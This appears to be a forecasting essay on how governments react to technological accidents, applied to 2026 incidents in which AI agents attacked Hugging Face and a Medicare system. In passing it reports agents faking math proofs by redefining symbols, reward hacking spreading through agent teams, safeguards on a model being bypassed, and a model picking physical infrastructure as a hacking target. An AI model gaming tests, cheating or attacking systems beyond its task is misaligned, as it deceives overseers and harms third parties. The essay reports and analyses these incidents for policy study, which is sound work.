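In an experiment, researchers know how many agents they started, so they can calculate the share that misbehaved. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes a study of agents working on mathematical proofs. One agent discovered that it could make an unproven conjecture trivially true by redefining its symbols, without changing its text. The platform saved every accepted proof in a shared library, where agents looking to learn good technique found fraudulent proofs.

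For 100 independent agents, a result of 14% would imply a true rate between about 8% and 22%. These agents read one another's work, so the uncertainty is larger. Still, the result is a rate with a known denominator, and it comes from a company other than OpenAI.

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested whether one agent's cheating leads others to cheat, using 17 preregistered experiments on about 20,000 agents and six leading models. In the first experiment, 720 agents worked alone on 20 problems. Some versions of the problems had sound tests, some had one faulty test, and some had two tests that contradicted each other. A quarter of the agents saw only the task. The others also saw a cheat that worked, presented as an anonymous piece of code, a teammate's accepted answer, or an accepted answer with a higher score.

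Later experiments put agents into teams of 4 or 16 with a shared record of which answers had been accepted. They varied who had written the cheat and how many teammates had used it. Among agents that rarely cheated alone, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. Marking the cheat as rejected did little to reduce cheating, and the cheating carried over to new tasks. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

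Vaid decided which agents saw a cheat, so the difference can't be due to dishonest agents seeking out other cheats. Selection may still have contributed to the 90% at Hugging Face, but a group can clearly draw in agents that would have behaved well on their own.

Tests of single agents can also understate how often agents cheat in teams. Suppose 2% of agents cheat when alone. In a team of 16, the chance that at least one cheats is 1 − 0.98¹⁶, or 28%. If the others all see that agent succeed and 94% copy it, about a quarter of all agents in such teams will end up cheating. In a group of 256, the chance of at least one cheat is over 99%, so nearly every group would have one for the others to copy. A company that moves from single agents to large teams should expect more misconduct even if it never changes the model.

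I would not stretch the result much further than that.

 14 of the 17 experiments used a single model, and gaming a test is a much milder offence than breaking into another company.

### The records that would settle it

Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, set out what an investigator needs in order to find the cause of an incident. They divide causes into system factors, such as training data and learning methods; contextual factors, such as the task and the available tools; and cognitive errors, such as misunderstanding an instruction. Each of the explanations of the breach depends on a different kind of record:

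- To test Woodward's explanation, investigators need the instructions and the agent's reasoning, which can show whether it understood the limits. The written reasoning may not match what actually produced the action.
- For Spies's, they need the task, the scoring code and the state of the tools, to establish whether an honest solution existed.
- Shlegeris's and Starlight's both require training records and a log of changes to the model, and ideally access to the model itself so that investigators can rerun the incident.
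- The general explanation needs the same records from several companies, in a form that allows comparison.

Wijk and colleagues could read the agents' reasoning, which is why the August reports were so informative about Woodward's explanation. They could not query the internal model, and their agreement with OpenAI did not cover how the behaviour arose in training. All public information about that comes from OpenAI. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants outside investigators to examine whether particular training runs reinforced the misconduct and whether the developer's planned fixes would address the cause. METR acknowledges that a full investigation could take weeks or months.

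Calculating incident rates would also require companies to publish the number of comparable runs, the attempts their barriers blocked, and the times an agent stopped or asked for help. Bouke looked for this information in 102 safety evaluations and the 22 incidents, and found none for which everything the calculation requires was public.

Some of the evidence may be deleted before anyone asks for it. Ezell and colleagues noted in 2025 that Anthropic kept customers' inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and that some customers of Anthropic and OpenAI had agreements under which the companies stored nothing. The Medicare breach happened on 18 June 2026, and OpenAI detected it on 11 August, 54 days later. It occurred in an evaluation, where a company can keep its own logs for as long as it likes. If a customer's agent had done the same thing and detection had taken as long, the records would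 already have been deleted under a 30-day rule.

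## How often technological accidents have changed policy

Forecasters have to study AI systems themselves to judge capability and propensity, but they can estimate the chance of a government response from the base rate, which is how often one followed comparable accidents in older technologies. After each of twelve well-known accidents, from the drug thalidomide to a Cruise robotaxi, officials held a hearing or inquiry within a year, and regulators acted after nearly all of them. A new national law followed seven of the twelve within three years. That rate is probably too high to use directly in a forecast, because people tend to remember the accidents that led to laws.

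### Why attention often fades without a law

Political scientists call a sudden, harmful, widely noticed event that draws public and official attention to a problem a focusing event. The term comes from John Kingdon, who worked on US health and transport policy in the 1970s and 1980s, according to Maricopa Community Colleges' *Policy Streams and “Windows” of Opportunity*. Kingdon described policymaking as three streams that mostly run separately:

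- Problems compete for officials' attention. Officials learn of them from statistics, from complaints about existing programmes and from crises.
- Proposals are worked on by specialists, often for years before any politician wants them.
- Politics includes the public mood, who holds office and what interest groups will accept.

In Kingdon's model, a "policy window" opens when the streams of problems, policies and politics meet, and someone with a proposal ready may then get it adopted. An accident mainly affects the stream of problems. It doesn't produce a workable bill, and it may not change the minds of a hostile majority. Kingdon thought that a crisis rarely moved an issue up the agenda by itself and usually reinforced a concern people already had.

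The political scientist Thomas Birkland tightened Kingdon's loose definition of a focusing event in *After Disaster*, which compares earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. Birkland required the event to be sudden and fairly rare, and to harm a definable place or community or reveal the possibility of greater harm to it. Policymakers and the public must also learn of it at almost the same time. Birkland called such events "potential" focusing events because nobody can tell in advance which ones will matter.

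Two disasters with similar damage can have different political effects. According to course notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, Birkland found that earthquake politics centred on reducing future damage, while hurricane politics centred on relief for the victims. The notes attribute the difference to a broad and cohesive coalition of people working on earthquakes. Hurricanes had no such coalition, so fewer people were ready to turn a disaster into a demand for prevention.

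According to the studies reviewed in *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021), most disasters bring a burst of negative news coverage and official attention, but many never lead the government to consider new policies. School shootings in the United States, for example, get enormous attention but seldom lead to new law, partly because rival groups put forward many competing accounts of the problem. By contrast, the Exxon Valdez oil spill of 1989 ended a long deadlock in Congress, which passed the Oil Pollution Act the following year.

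Researchers often measure attention by counting newspaper stories and entries in the Congressional Record, the official transcript of congressional debates. DeLeo and colleagues did this for COVID-19 and earlier epidemics. They found that COVID-19 had a profound effect on both measures but had not yet led to robust learning that would help with similar hazards. They also caution that a new law doesn't prove that anyone has learned from an event, since many laws just give existing programmes more money. A claim that an accident "put the issue on the agenda" is therefore mostly evidence of how much the issue was discussed.

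The direct harm an accident causes is a poor guide to how much attention it gets. The reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partially melted down on 28 March 1979. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident* reports that the small radioactive releases had no detectable health effects, yet the accident led to sweeping changes in operator training, emergency planning and oversight. *Perception of risk* (1987), by the psychologist Paul Slovic, argues that people treat an accident as a signal of what else might happen, and that the signal is strongest when the technology is unfamiliar and they dread its worst case. A harmless reactor accident may therefore convince people that nobody has nuclear technology under control, even though a train crash that kills many people can leave their view of trains unchanged.

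Slovic's idea implies that the tenth agent break-in will alarm the public less than the first, unless it is much worse. But Slovic studied how people judge risks, so the claim that public alarm leads to legislation needs separate evidence.

### Twelve accidents and what followed

Times in the table are measured from when the public learned of the harm or, for the Boeing 737 MAX, from the first crash. Agency action means that a regulator or other executive body issued a binding rule, order or penalty, or removed the product. A law counts if it was national, responded at least partly to the accident and placed new duties on the industry. A halt counts if officials stopped the technology for at least a month and the stop applied beyond the company involved. The table omits hearings and inquiries because all twelve accidents had at least one within a year. The U.S. Congress's *Report of the President's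 Commission on Three Mile Island Accident* (1980) is the printed record of a hearing that Senate and House subcommittees held jointly seven months after the meltdown.

| Accident, country and start date | Deaths | First agency action | New national law | Wider halt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thalidomide, US, November 1961 | Yes | Recovery of supplies, 1962 | Kefauver-Harris Amendments, October 1962 | No |
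| Three Mile Island, US, March 1979 | No | Safety orders to reactor operators, 1979 | NRC authorisation act requiring emergency plans, June 1980 | Pause in reactor licensing, 1979–80 |
| Bhopal gas leak, India, December 1984 | Yes | Environment (Protection) Rules, November 1986 | Environment (Protection) Act, May 1986 | No |
| Chernobyl, Soviet Union, April 1986 | Yes | Changes to similar reactors, from 1986 | None | No |
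| Deepwater Horizon, US, April 2010 | Yes | Drilling ban, May 2010 | None on safety | Deepwater drilling, May–October 2010 |
| Flash crash, US, May 2010 | No | Trading pauses for single shares, June 2010 | None | No |
| Fukushima, Japan, March 2011 | Yes | Emergency safety orders, March 2011 | Act creating the Nuclear Regulation Authority, June 2012 | All reactors offline by May 2012 |
| Equifax data breach, US, September 2017 | No | State regulators' order, June 2018 | Free credit freezes, May 2018 | No |
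| Uber self-driving car, US, March 2018 | Yes | Arizona suspends Uber's tests, March 2018 | None | No |
| Boeing 737 MAX, US, October 2018 | Yes | Emergency directive to airlines, November 2018 | Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, December 2020 | Aircraft grounded, March 2019 to November 2020 |
| Colonial Pipeline, US, May 2021 | No | Pipeline security directive, May 2021 | Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act, March 2022 | No |
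| Cruise robotaxi, US, October 2023 | No | California suspends Cruise's permits, October 2023 | None | No |

Several entries are debatable. Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act eleven weeks after the flash crash, in which US share prices plunged and recovered within minutes, but it was responding to the 2008 financial crisis. A 2012 law sent most of the Deepwater Horizon fines to the Gulf states but did not change how companies drill. The Equifax law barely counts. It made credit bureaus freeze people's files for free, but this was one clause in a bill that mainly loosened banking rules and did little about how companies protect data.

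The choice of country also affects the results. Each accident is coded for the country where it happened, except the 737 MAX and thalidomide, which are coded for the United States. The two MAX crashes were in Indonesia and Ethiopia, but the US regulator had certified the aircraft. Most thalidomide victims were born outside the United States, and coding the American response makes finding a quick law more likely. West Germany, where the drug was developed, did not amend its drug law until 1964.

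### From counts to probabilities

If k of n past accidents led to some response, the obvious estimate for the next one is k/n. With few cases this gives silly answers. Twelve hearings after twelve accidents would make the next hearing 100% certain. Laplace's rule of succession avoids this by adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure:

probability = (k + 1) / (n + 2)

For hearings, that is 13/14, or 93%.

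| Response | Within one year | Within three years |
|---|---|---|
| Hearing or official inquiry | 12 of 12, so 93% | 12 of 12, so 93% |
| Agency action | 11 of 12, so 86% | 12 of 12, so 93% |
| New national law | 3 of 12, so 29% | 7 of 12, so 57% |
| Wider halt | 3 of 12, so 29% | 4 of 12, so 36% |

Changing one entry moves any of these figures by about seven points. The uncertainty from having only twelve cases is larger. If they were a random sample of accidents, there would be a 90% chance that the true three-year rate for laws was between roughly 35% and 78%.

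The median gap between an accident and its law was about 15 months, so a forecasting question that closes a year after an accident will miss more than half of the laws. Nine of the accidents had led to no law after a year, and four of those nine led to one in the next two years. By the same rule, if a year has passed without a law, a forecaster should still put the chance of one in the next two years at about 45%. DeLeo and colleagues describe windows for policy change as fairly short, closing when the public and media lose interest. The two findings can both be true if legislators start work while an accident is in the news and finish long afterwards, as Congress did with the 737 MAX.

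### Choosing which accidents to compare

Bhopal killed thousands of people and the Hugging Face breach killed nobody, so someone forecasting the response to an agent break-in might object to comparing them. The forecaster can meet this objection by narrowing the reference class, the set of past cases chosen as comparable. All figures below are for three years.

| Reference class | Cases | New national law | Wider halt |
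|---|---|---|---|
| All twelve | 12 | 7, so 57% | 4, so 36% |
| Accidents with deaths | 7 | 4, so 56% | 3, so 44% |
| Accidents without deaths | 5 | 3, so 57% | 1, so 29% |
| Software and data (flash crash, Equifax, Uber, Colonial, Cruise) | 5 | 2, so 43% | 0, so 14% |
| Self-driving cars only | 2 | 0, so 25% | 0, so 25% |

Removing the deadly accidents leaves the chance of a law unchanged. It lowers the chance of a halt, though that difference depends on two or three cases. Counting only software and data accidents lowers both chances. The 737 MAX could be counted among them, since faulty flight-control software contributed to both crashes. Including it would raise the chance of a law in this group to 50% and of a halt to 25%.

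The self-driving row shows the problem with narrowing the reference class too far. It includes only two accidents, and neither led to a national law or a wider halt. The formula still gives each outcome a 25% chance because the imaginary cases carry as much weight as the real ones, so the estimates mostly reflect the formula's assumptions.

An agent intrusion that kills no one seems closest to the software and data class. A catastrophe in which agents killed people would be closer to the full twelve, and might alarm people more than any of them. A forecast should therefore give the two events different chances of leading to a law, even if headlines call both AI accidents.

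### The accidents people forget

AI Impacts' *Examples of Warning Signs* (2023) collects events from the history of other technologies to help people understand how policy develops. The list is useful for finding out how an accident can lead to action, but selection bias makes it unsuitable for estimating how often accidents do. People remember thalidomide and Three Mile Island partly because they changed the rules, and events that nobody treated as a warning are unlikely to be on such a list.

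One check is to add large accidents that didn't lead to new laws. Target, Home Depot, Anthem, Yahoo, Marriott and Capital One disclosed huge data breaches between 2013 and 2019. None led within three years to a national law that placed new duties on companies holding consumers' data. With these six included, laws followed 7 of 18 accidents, and the estimate falls from 57% to 40%. In the software and data class it falls from 43% to 23%, and the chance of a halt falls from 14% to 8%. This correction may be too large, since the six were chosen because no law followed. But they were easy to find, and a thorough search would turn up many more accidents that few people now remember.

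The best way around the problem is to start with places instead of famous events. *Exposure to natural hazard events unassociated with policy change* (Nohrstedt, Mazzoleni and colleagues, 2021) did this for natural disasters in 85 countries. Each country had scored its own progress on 22 activities, such as early warning and preparedness, on a scale from 1 to 5. The paper compared the change in those scores from 2007–2011 to 2011–2015 with the disasters each country suffered in the earlier period, measured by deaths, economic losses, people affected and number of events relative to the country's own long-term average.

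Countries with worse or more frequent disasters did not improve their policies more. The relationship was very weak and, if anything, slightly negative. Australia's deaths from natural hazards were almost three times its long-term average and Canada's were well below average, yet neither country's policies changed much.

The same data show how a study of disasters alone could easily mislead. Sixty-three of the countries reported progress. Anyone who looked only at those with bad disasters would have seen many improvements and might have credited the disasters, without noticing that countries without them were improving too. Nohrstedt and colleagues relied on governments' own scores, and floods and storms, unlike technological accidents, usually involve no company to blame. Still, theirs is the only evidence here with a proper comparison group, and it is a strong reason to distrust the 57%.

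### Laws that were already on the way

The details of the thalidomide case make it a much weaker example of a disaster that produced a law than its standard use suggests. The drug caused more than ten thousand birth defects worldwide, according to the Embryo Project Encyclopedia's *US Regulatory Response to Thalidomide (1950-2000)*. About 20,000 Americans had taken it in a loosely controlled trial, although the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had refused to approve it for sale. The FDA identified 17 cases of thalidomide-linked birth defects in the United States.

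Senator Estes Kefauver began holding hearings on the drug industry in 1959, two years before the world learned that thalidomide caused birth defects. According to the FDA, he was then concerned with prices and misleading advertising. Thalidomide later drew public attention to a bill already before Congress, which passed it unanimously. President Kennedy signed it on 10 October 1962. The final law left out Kefauver's price controls, but it required companies to prove that their drugs worked, not only that they were safe.

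Kefauver's bill required proof that drugs work, which would not have protected anyone from thalidomide, an effective sedative. The bill passed because it was available when people wanted something done, as Kingdon's account predicts. Forecasters may therefore learn more about what a law passed after an accident will contain from the bills already in circulation than from the accident report.

The Colonial Pipeline attack is a similar case. Criminals attacked the company's computers with ransomware in May 2021, the company shut down its pipeline, and drivers in the south-eastern United States queued for petrol. The law that followed requires operators of critical infrastructure to report cyberattacks. Senators had been asking for such a law since the discovery of the SolarWinds espionage campaign in late 2020, so it might well have passed without the petrol queues.

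A little algebra separates the laws that accidents caused from those that would have passed anyway. Let p be the chance of a law within three years if no accident happens, and let c be the chance that an accident brings about a law that would not otherwise have passed. Then:

P(law after an accident) = 1 − (1 − p) × (1 − c)

Nobody knows p for these industries, but suppose it was 30%. If laws follow 57% of accidents, c is 39%. If they follow 40%, the figure that includes the forgotten breaches, c is 14%. So correcting for selection removes well over half of the accident's apparent effect.

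A forecaster who, before an incident, gave a new national AI law a 50% chance of passing within three years would raise the forecast to 69% with c at 39%, or to 57% with c at 14%. The forecaster shouldn't replace the old number with the base rate, because it makes no sense for someone who already thought a law 70% likely to cut the forecast to 57% after something went wrong.

### One accident, several governments

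Countries reacted very differently to the Fukushima accident. In Japan, where an earthquake and tsunami had disabled the plant's cooling, every reactor was offline fourteen months later. Germany had no accident of its own, but its parliament voted within four months to close all its reactors by the end of 2022. Eleven months after the meltdowns, the US nuclear regulator approved construction of two new reactors, the first such approval since the 1970s.

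When Germany acted quickly after Fukushima, it already had a nuclear phase-out law to return to. An earlier government had passed the law, and Angela Merkel's government had postponed the phase-out only months before the accident. A large anti-nuclear movement wanted the original law restored. Governments had diverged in much the same way after Chernobyl. Italians voted against nuclear power in a referendum in November 1987, while France went on building reactors.

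After an accident, the prediction "a major government passes a law" is much more likely to come true than "Congress passes a law". If five governments each had a 40% chance of passing a law after the same accident, and decided independently, there would be a 92% chance (1 − 0.6⁵) that at least one would pass it. The real figure would be lower because governments copy one another. The base rates above are for a single named country, so they are too low for a question about any major government.

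International agreements follow a different pattern again. Within five months of Chernobyl, governments had adopted two treaties through the International Atomic Energy Agency, one on early notice of nuclear accidents and one on assistance. Fukushima had the same top rating on the international severity scale, but the agency's members adopted only a non-binding action plan. The agency existed both times, so its existence alone can't explain the difference. Chernobyl's fallout crossed Europe while the Soviet government kept quiet, which exposed the specific lack of a treaty obliging countries to warn their neighbours.

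### What predicts a response

There is only weak evidence that politicians act once enough people have died. In the twelve cases, laws followed 57% of the deadly accidents and 60% of the others, before any correction for small numbers. Nohrstedt and colleagues found no effect of deaths in a much larger sample, but DeLeo and colleagues, citing work on floods and other disasters, list severity among the conditions that can make an event more influential. Deaths may matter more for decisions to halt a technology's use than for laws. Regulators let the 737 MAX keep flying after the first crash killed 189 people, and grounded it worldwide within days of the second, which killed another 157. The number of deaths had nearly doubled, but the second crash also made it much harder to believe that the first was a freak event.

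That sequence fits research cited by DeLeo and colleagues, which found that policy windows tend to open as experience of a problem accumulates rather than after one-off events. A law can therefore be more likely after a third incident than after the first, even though each new incident is less surprising.

A clear culprit gives the public someone to blame and legislators something to forbid, but it may also lead officials to punish one company and leave the rules for everyone else alone. The flash crash had no clear culprit, and no law followed. Regulators first pointed to a large sale by a mutual fund, and five years later prosecutors charged a trader in London with contributing to the crash. BP was an obvious culprit after Deepwater Horizon, but the safety bill that the House of Representatives passed that summer never got through the Senate. In the Cruise case, California found that the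 company had withheld information about how its car had dragged an injured pedestrian. Cruise lost its permits, and the other robotaxi companies kept driving.

A ready proposal has the best support of the four, from Kingdon's theory and from the histories of thalidomide, Colonial Pipeline and the German phase-out. In most of these cases a law passed, so the selection problem applies here too. A ready proposal helps only if the accident seems to support it. In March 2018 Congress was considering bills to let companies put many more self-driving cars on the road when one of Uber's test cars killed a pedestrian in Arizona. The bills stalled and expired at the end of the year.

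Having a regulator already in place seems to help governments act quickly. US agencies already had authority over reactors, offshore drilling, aircraft and share trading, and they all issued orders within weeks or months. India had much weaker environmental regulation in 1984, and its first national rules came almost two years after Bhopal. None of the wider halts in the table had to wait for a new law, because officials used powers or leverage they already had. The evidence is thin because all twelve industries had some kind of regulator, so there is no unregulated case for comparison.

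Twelve cases are too few to rank these factors with any confidence. Suppose five of the six accidents with some factor led to laws, compared with two of the six without it. A split at least that uneven would occur by chance about a quarter of the time. A yes-or-no table also can't show how substantial each response was. *Policy Shock*, a book comparing oil spills, nuclear accidents and financial crises, found responses ranging from "cosmetically masking inaction" to tighter standards. The law that followed Colonial Pipeline counts as a yes from March 2022, but the agency responsible for the detailed reporting rules didn't even propose them until April 2024.

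## What governments and companies did after the 2026 incidents

By 4 December 2026, four and a half months after OpenAI admitted its models had attacked Hugging Face, Congress had passed no law in response. Officials had sent letters and a subpoena, and six companies had signed a voluntary accord. The toughest US action of the year, an order that took two Anthropic models offline, came in June, before the breach. Forecasters who attribute everything governments did in 2026 to the breach will overestimate how strongly governments will respond to the next incident.

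### What was already under way by mid-July

The US government began to change course in April, when Anthropic announced its Mythos model. Until then, the Trump administration had dismissed warnings about AI and national security and had mostly tried to override state AI safety laws, according to *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026). Later that month, OpenAI and Anthropic briefed the House Homeland Security Committee (Axios, *OpenAI, Anthropic meet with House committee over advanced cyber models*, 2026).

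On 2 June President Trump issued an executive order asking companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess new models before release. Cameron (2026), in *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance*, called it a drastic shift. The order disclaimed any mandatory licensing, but officials soon went further than the order. *OpenAI’s rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (Kahn and Forlini, 2026) reports that the government imposed export controls on Fable and Mythos after Amazon found a way around the hacking safeguards on Anthropic's Fable model. Anthropic had to switch both off for everyone, including its own staff. Officials lifted the controls within three weeks, once Anthropic had strengthened the safeguards. They also asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI then released widely on 9 July, the day the attack on Hugging Face began.

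Congress had also begun to act on AI. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, had written a long discussion draft, *The Great American AI Act* (2026), dated 2 June in the copy on Trahan's office website. It would have overridden state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The House Homeland Security Committee's cybersecurity subcommittee held a hearing on AI in June. In mid-July, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a plan for an AI standards body modelled on FINRA, the US brokerage industry's self-regulator.

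### Washington after OpenAI's admission

On 23 July, two days after OpenAI's announcement, Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act. It would require large AI developers to undergo independent audits and publish transparency reports, and it supplied legislative text for one part of their earlier draft, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. *Congress moves at tech pace* notes that seven weeks from draft to bill is fast for Congress on any subject. However, the process began too early for the breach to have been the reason for the bill.

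The first official letters became public on 3 August. In one, dated 31 July, the Republican chairman and senior Democrat of the same cybersecurity subcommittee asked OpenAI for a briefing. They also raised the complaint that guardrails on AI models can stop defenders from using them to investigate an attack (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026). Hugging Face had turned to a Chinese model for that reason. Andrew Lohn of Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told Kahn and Forlini that US policy should therefore support competitive open models, while Robert Trager of Oxford expected governments to restrict open models.

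The Iowa Attorney General's Office (2026) sent the other, harsher letter on behalf of fifteen states, all with Republican attorneys general. The attorneys general told OpenAI to preserve eleven categories of records, protect whistleblowers and stop all tests that prompt its models to attempt advanced hacking. They also warned that the company might have broken consumer-protection and data-privacy laws. They described the agents as trying to steal an answer key, an explanation that the August investigation later overturned. Three weeks after the letter, the Alabama Attorney General's Office (2026) issued a subpoena, which, unlike the letters, OpenAI was legally required to answer.

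On 10 August, 29 members of Congress led by the Democrats Greg Casar and Doris Matsui demanded OpenAI's logs, and 22 signed a similar letter to Anthropic. They wanted both chief executives to testify under oath, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *House Democrats demand OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs testify on AI hacking incidents*. Both companies replied, but the Office of Rep. Greg Casar (2026) called the replies insufficient on 2 September because OpenAI had not released the logs. Senators questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, on 3 December about a separate issue, chips reaching China.

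In the same weeks, the White House finished work it had started in June on a voluntary framework for government review of new models. It met the leading companies and settled the framework on 4 August, according to *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026). It had no plans to publish the text, according to *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026).

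Congress then largely stopped acting on AI. The Senate was in recess until 14 September, even as the German wiki episode came out (Irwin, *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount*, 4 September 2026). Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal pressed for a vote on their AI bill once the Senate returned (Solender, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, 2026). But Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) found no consensus and reported that Trump still opposed regulation. House committees had approved eleven AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026).

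The White House chose to rely on company pledges. On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed an accord in which the companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to read the auditors' reports. Trump called it "morally binding" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). The accord leaves open the possibility of making these steps law later. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Trump also signed an order that day replacing the term "Artificial Intelligence" (White House, 2026, *Fact Sheet*), so forecasters who count executive orders without reading them would overstate the government's response.

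Carter (2026) reports in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* that in early October the president put the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, in charge of a new AI task force. In December the task force got the six companies to agree that each would hire its auditor, set up an internal safety-monitoring team and announce a timeline for technical controls by 31 December, then have minimum standards for those controls by 31 January. Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the pledges remain voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish.

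Stronger bills appeared late in the year. Rep. Sara Jacobs' office published an outline of the SAFE AI Act on 19 November (*Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026), and a full discussion draft followed within about two weeks. On 4 December, *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compared the bill with two rivals.

| Bill | Sponsors | Who tests the models | What the government could do |
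|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Trahan (Democrat) | Independent organisations | Block dangerous models, but set no binding safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Adam Schiff (Democrat) | Independent organisations | Refuse approval, which every advanced model would need before release |
| SAFE AI Act, draft | Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs (Democrats), Celeste Maloy (Republican) | Government evaluators inside the companies | Set binding standards, block models and limit how fast capabilities grow |

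None of the three bills would override stronger state laws. In June, a draft had needed such an override to win bipartisan support. Dropping it lost Republican support. Obernolte is not formally a sponsor of the revised FRONTIER Act, and only one Republican backs the SAFE AI Act. Toughening the bills has made them harder to pass under a Republican president.

### Europe, Australia and China

The European Commission, by contrast, already had a law it could use. Since 2 August 2026, a date set well before the breach, the EU's AI Act has allowed it to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine their developers. By mid-October the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain and test their models, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026). On 4 December Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that formal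 investigations could open that month. Some lawyers think the law's research exemption covers such tests, so an investigation may end without a penalty.

Australia also had an incident, the Medicare breach. The prime minister called it "completely unacceptable", and by November the government was planning tighter rules, according to Information Age.

Neither the developer nor the victim was in China. Even so, the country's economic planning agency announced on 3 November that China would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards covering the whole life of an AI system, according to ifeng's *China fits AI with a "safety valve"* (2026). That month, an essay in Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that frontier models already showed signs of escaping human constraints.

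### What the companies did

OpenAI reacted faster than any government. It deactivated and encrypted the internal research model and cut off its own researchers' access. Sam Altman then said in an interview that the company had paused training, but he didn't specify which models. The pause turned out to have lasted two weeks and affected one stage of training. Anyone who pushed back their whole timeline in July after hearing that OpenAI had paused training should have reversed most of that change.

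Even stopping one company entirely might change little. Scott Alexander guessed in Astral Codex Ten that removing any single company from the race would slow AI progress by less than 10%, because its staff and computing power would go to competitors. That is also why many employees wanted the government involved. In late July, more than 1,000 of them signed "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to deliberately slow automated AI development. Platformer later reported nearly 1,400 signatories. They included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Altman was not among them when Alexander wrote, although OpenAI's official account had shared the letter with apparent approval.

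The letter's signatories asked for preparation, so none of them promised to slow down. The letter is useful as evidence mainly because it made public how many senior people would accept a slowdown if their competitors did too.

Outside scrutiny continued after METR and Redwood Research investigated the breach. In October Anthropic gave six METR staff access similar to an employee's, according to its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) announced agreements with four outside groups in November. Those groups also publish independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential material and ask them to delay publication.

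On 30 November Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and raise each limit only after a company has shown adequate safeguards. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) reports that they suggested using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied four days later that companies could easily game that measure. The proposal can't slow anything at this stage, but competitors were at least discussing how to measure a limit.

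### Which responses the breach caused

Three checks help separate the breach's effects from changes that were coming anyway: whether the response was already planned, whether its text cites the incident, and whether similar governments acted without having had such an incident.

| Response | Planned before the breach? | Link to an incident | Credit due to the breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| June order and export controls | They came first | None possible | None |
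| FRONTIER Act, July version | Yes, in a draft dated 2 June | Introduced two days after OpenAI's admission | Very little |
| White House review framework | Yes, under the June order | Text is secret | Little |
| House and state letters, Alabama subpoena | No | They cite the breach directly | Almost all |
| September accord | Partly; self-regulation was under review in July | Presented as an answer to public fears | Some |
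| SAFE AI Act | Outline dates from November | Would make developers liable for unintended attacks on others | Some |
| European Commission's questions | Powers yes, questions no | They concern containment and testing | Most |
| Australia's plans | Unclear | The Medicare breach | Little |
| OpenAI's pause | No | Altman linked it to the breach | Almost all |

The responses that the breach most clearly caused were requests for information and one company's decision about its own training. These constrained the industry least. Nearly all the more ambitious measures have another possible cause, usually Mythos.

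Whether a policy text cites an incident can be a misleading sign of the incident's influence. On 16 September, a coalition including ARI (2026), an AI policy group, urged the Senate to pass binding standards and cited "this summer's wave of multi-agent AI incidents". Several members, such as the Future of Life Institute, had wanted binding rules long before that summer. The incidents gave them a better argument, which may have mattered, but the citation doesn't show that the incidents changed anyone's mind. A politician can also act on an incident without mentioning it.

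Comparing countries helps less than it did after Fukushima. China acted without an incident at home, which suggests either a cause that many countries share, such as the growing abilities of the models, or a reaction to the breach, which Chinese officials had read about. The best available comparison is the United States before July, when no agent was publicly known to have attacked anyone without being told to. The government had already restricted two models because of what they could do and because someone had got around their safeguards.

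The midterm elections could also explain the bills written since November. Democrats take control of Congress in January, and a party about to gain power has reasons to publish proposals even without the incidents.

### Why earlier warnings drew so little reaction

*What Makes a Warning Shot?* lists incidents from the previous nine months that officials mostly ignored. Anthropic's report on GTG-1002, the Chinese state hacking group, got front-page coverage in November 2025, and Congress responded with a hearing that also covered quantum and cloud computing. Hardly anyone in Washington reacted to two related attacks in Mexico. The first, on nine government agencies, exposed hundreds of millions of records, including those of domestic violence victims. In the second, at a water utility, Claude identified the systems that run the physical equipment as a target and worked out a route to them,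 although the attackers had shown no earlier interest in them.

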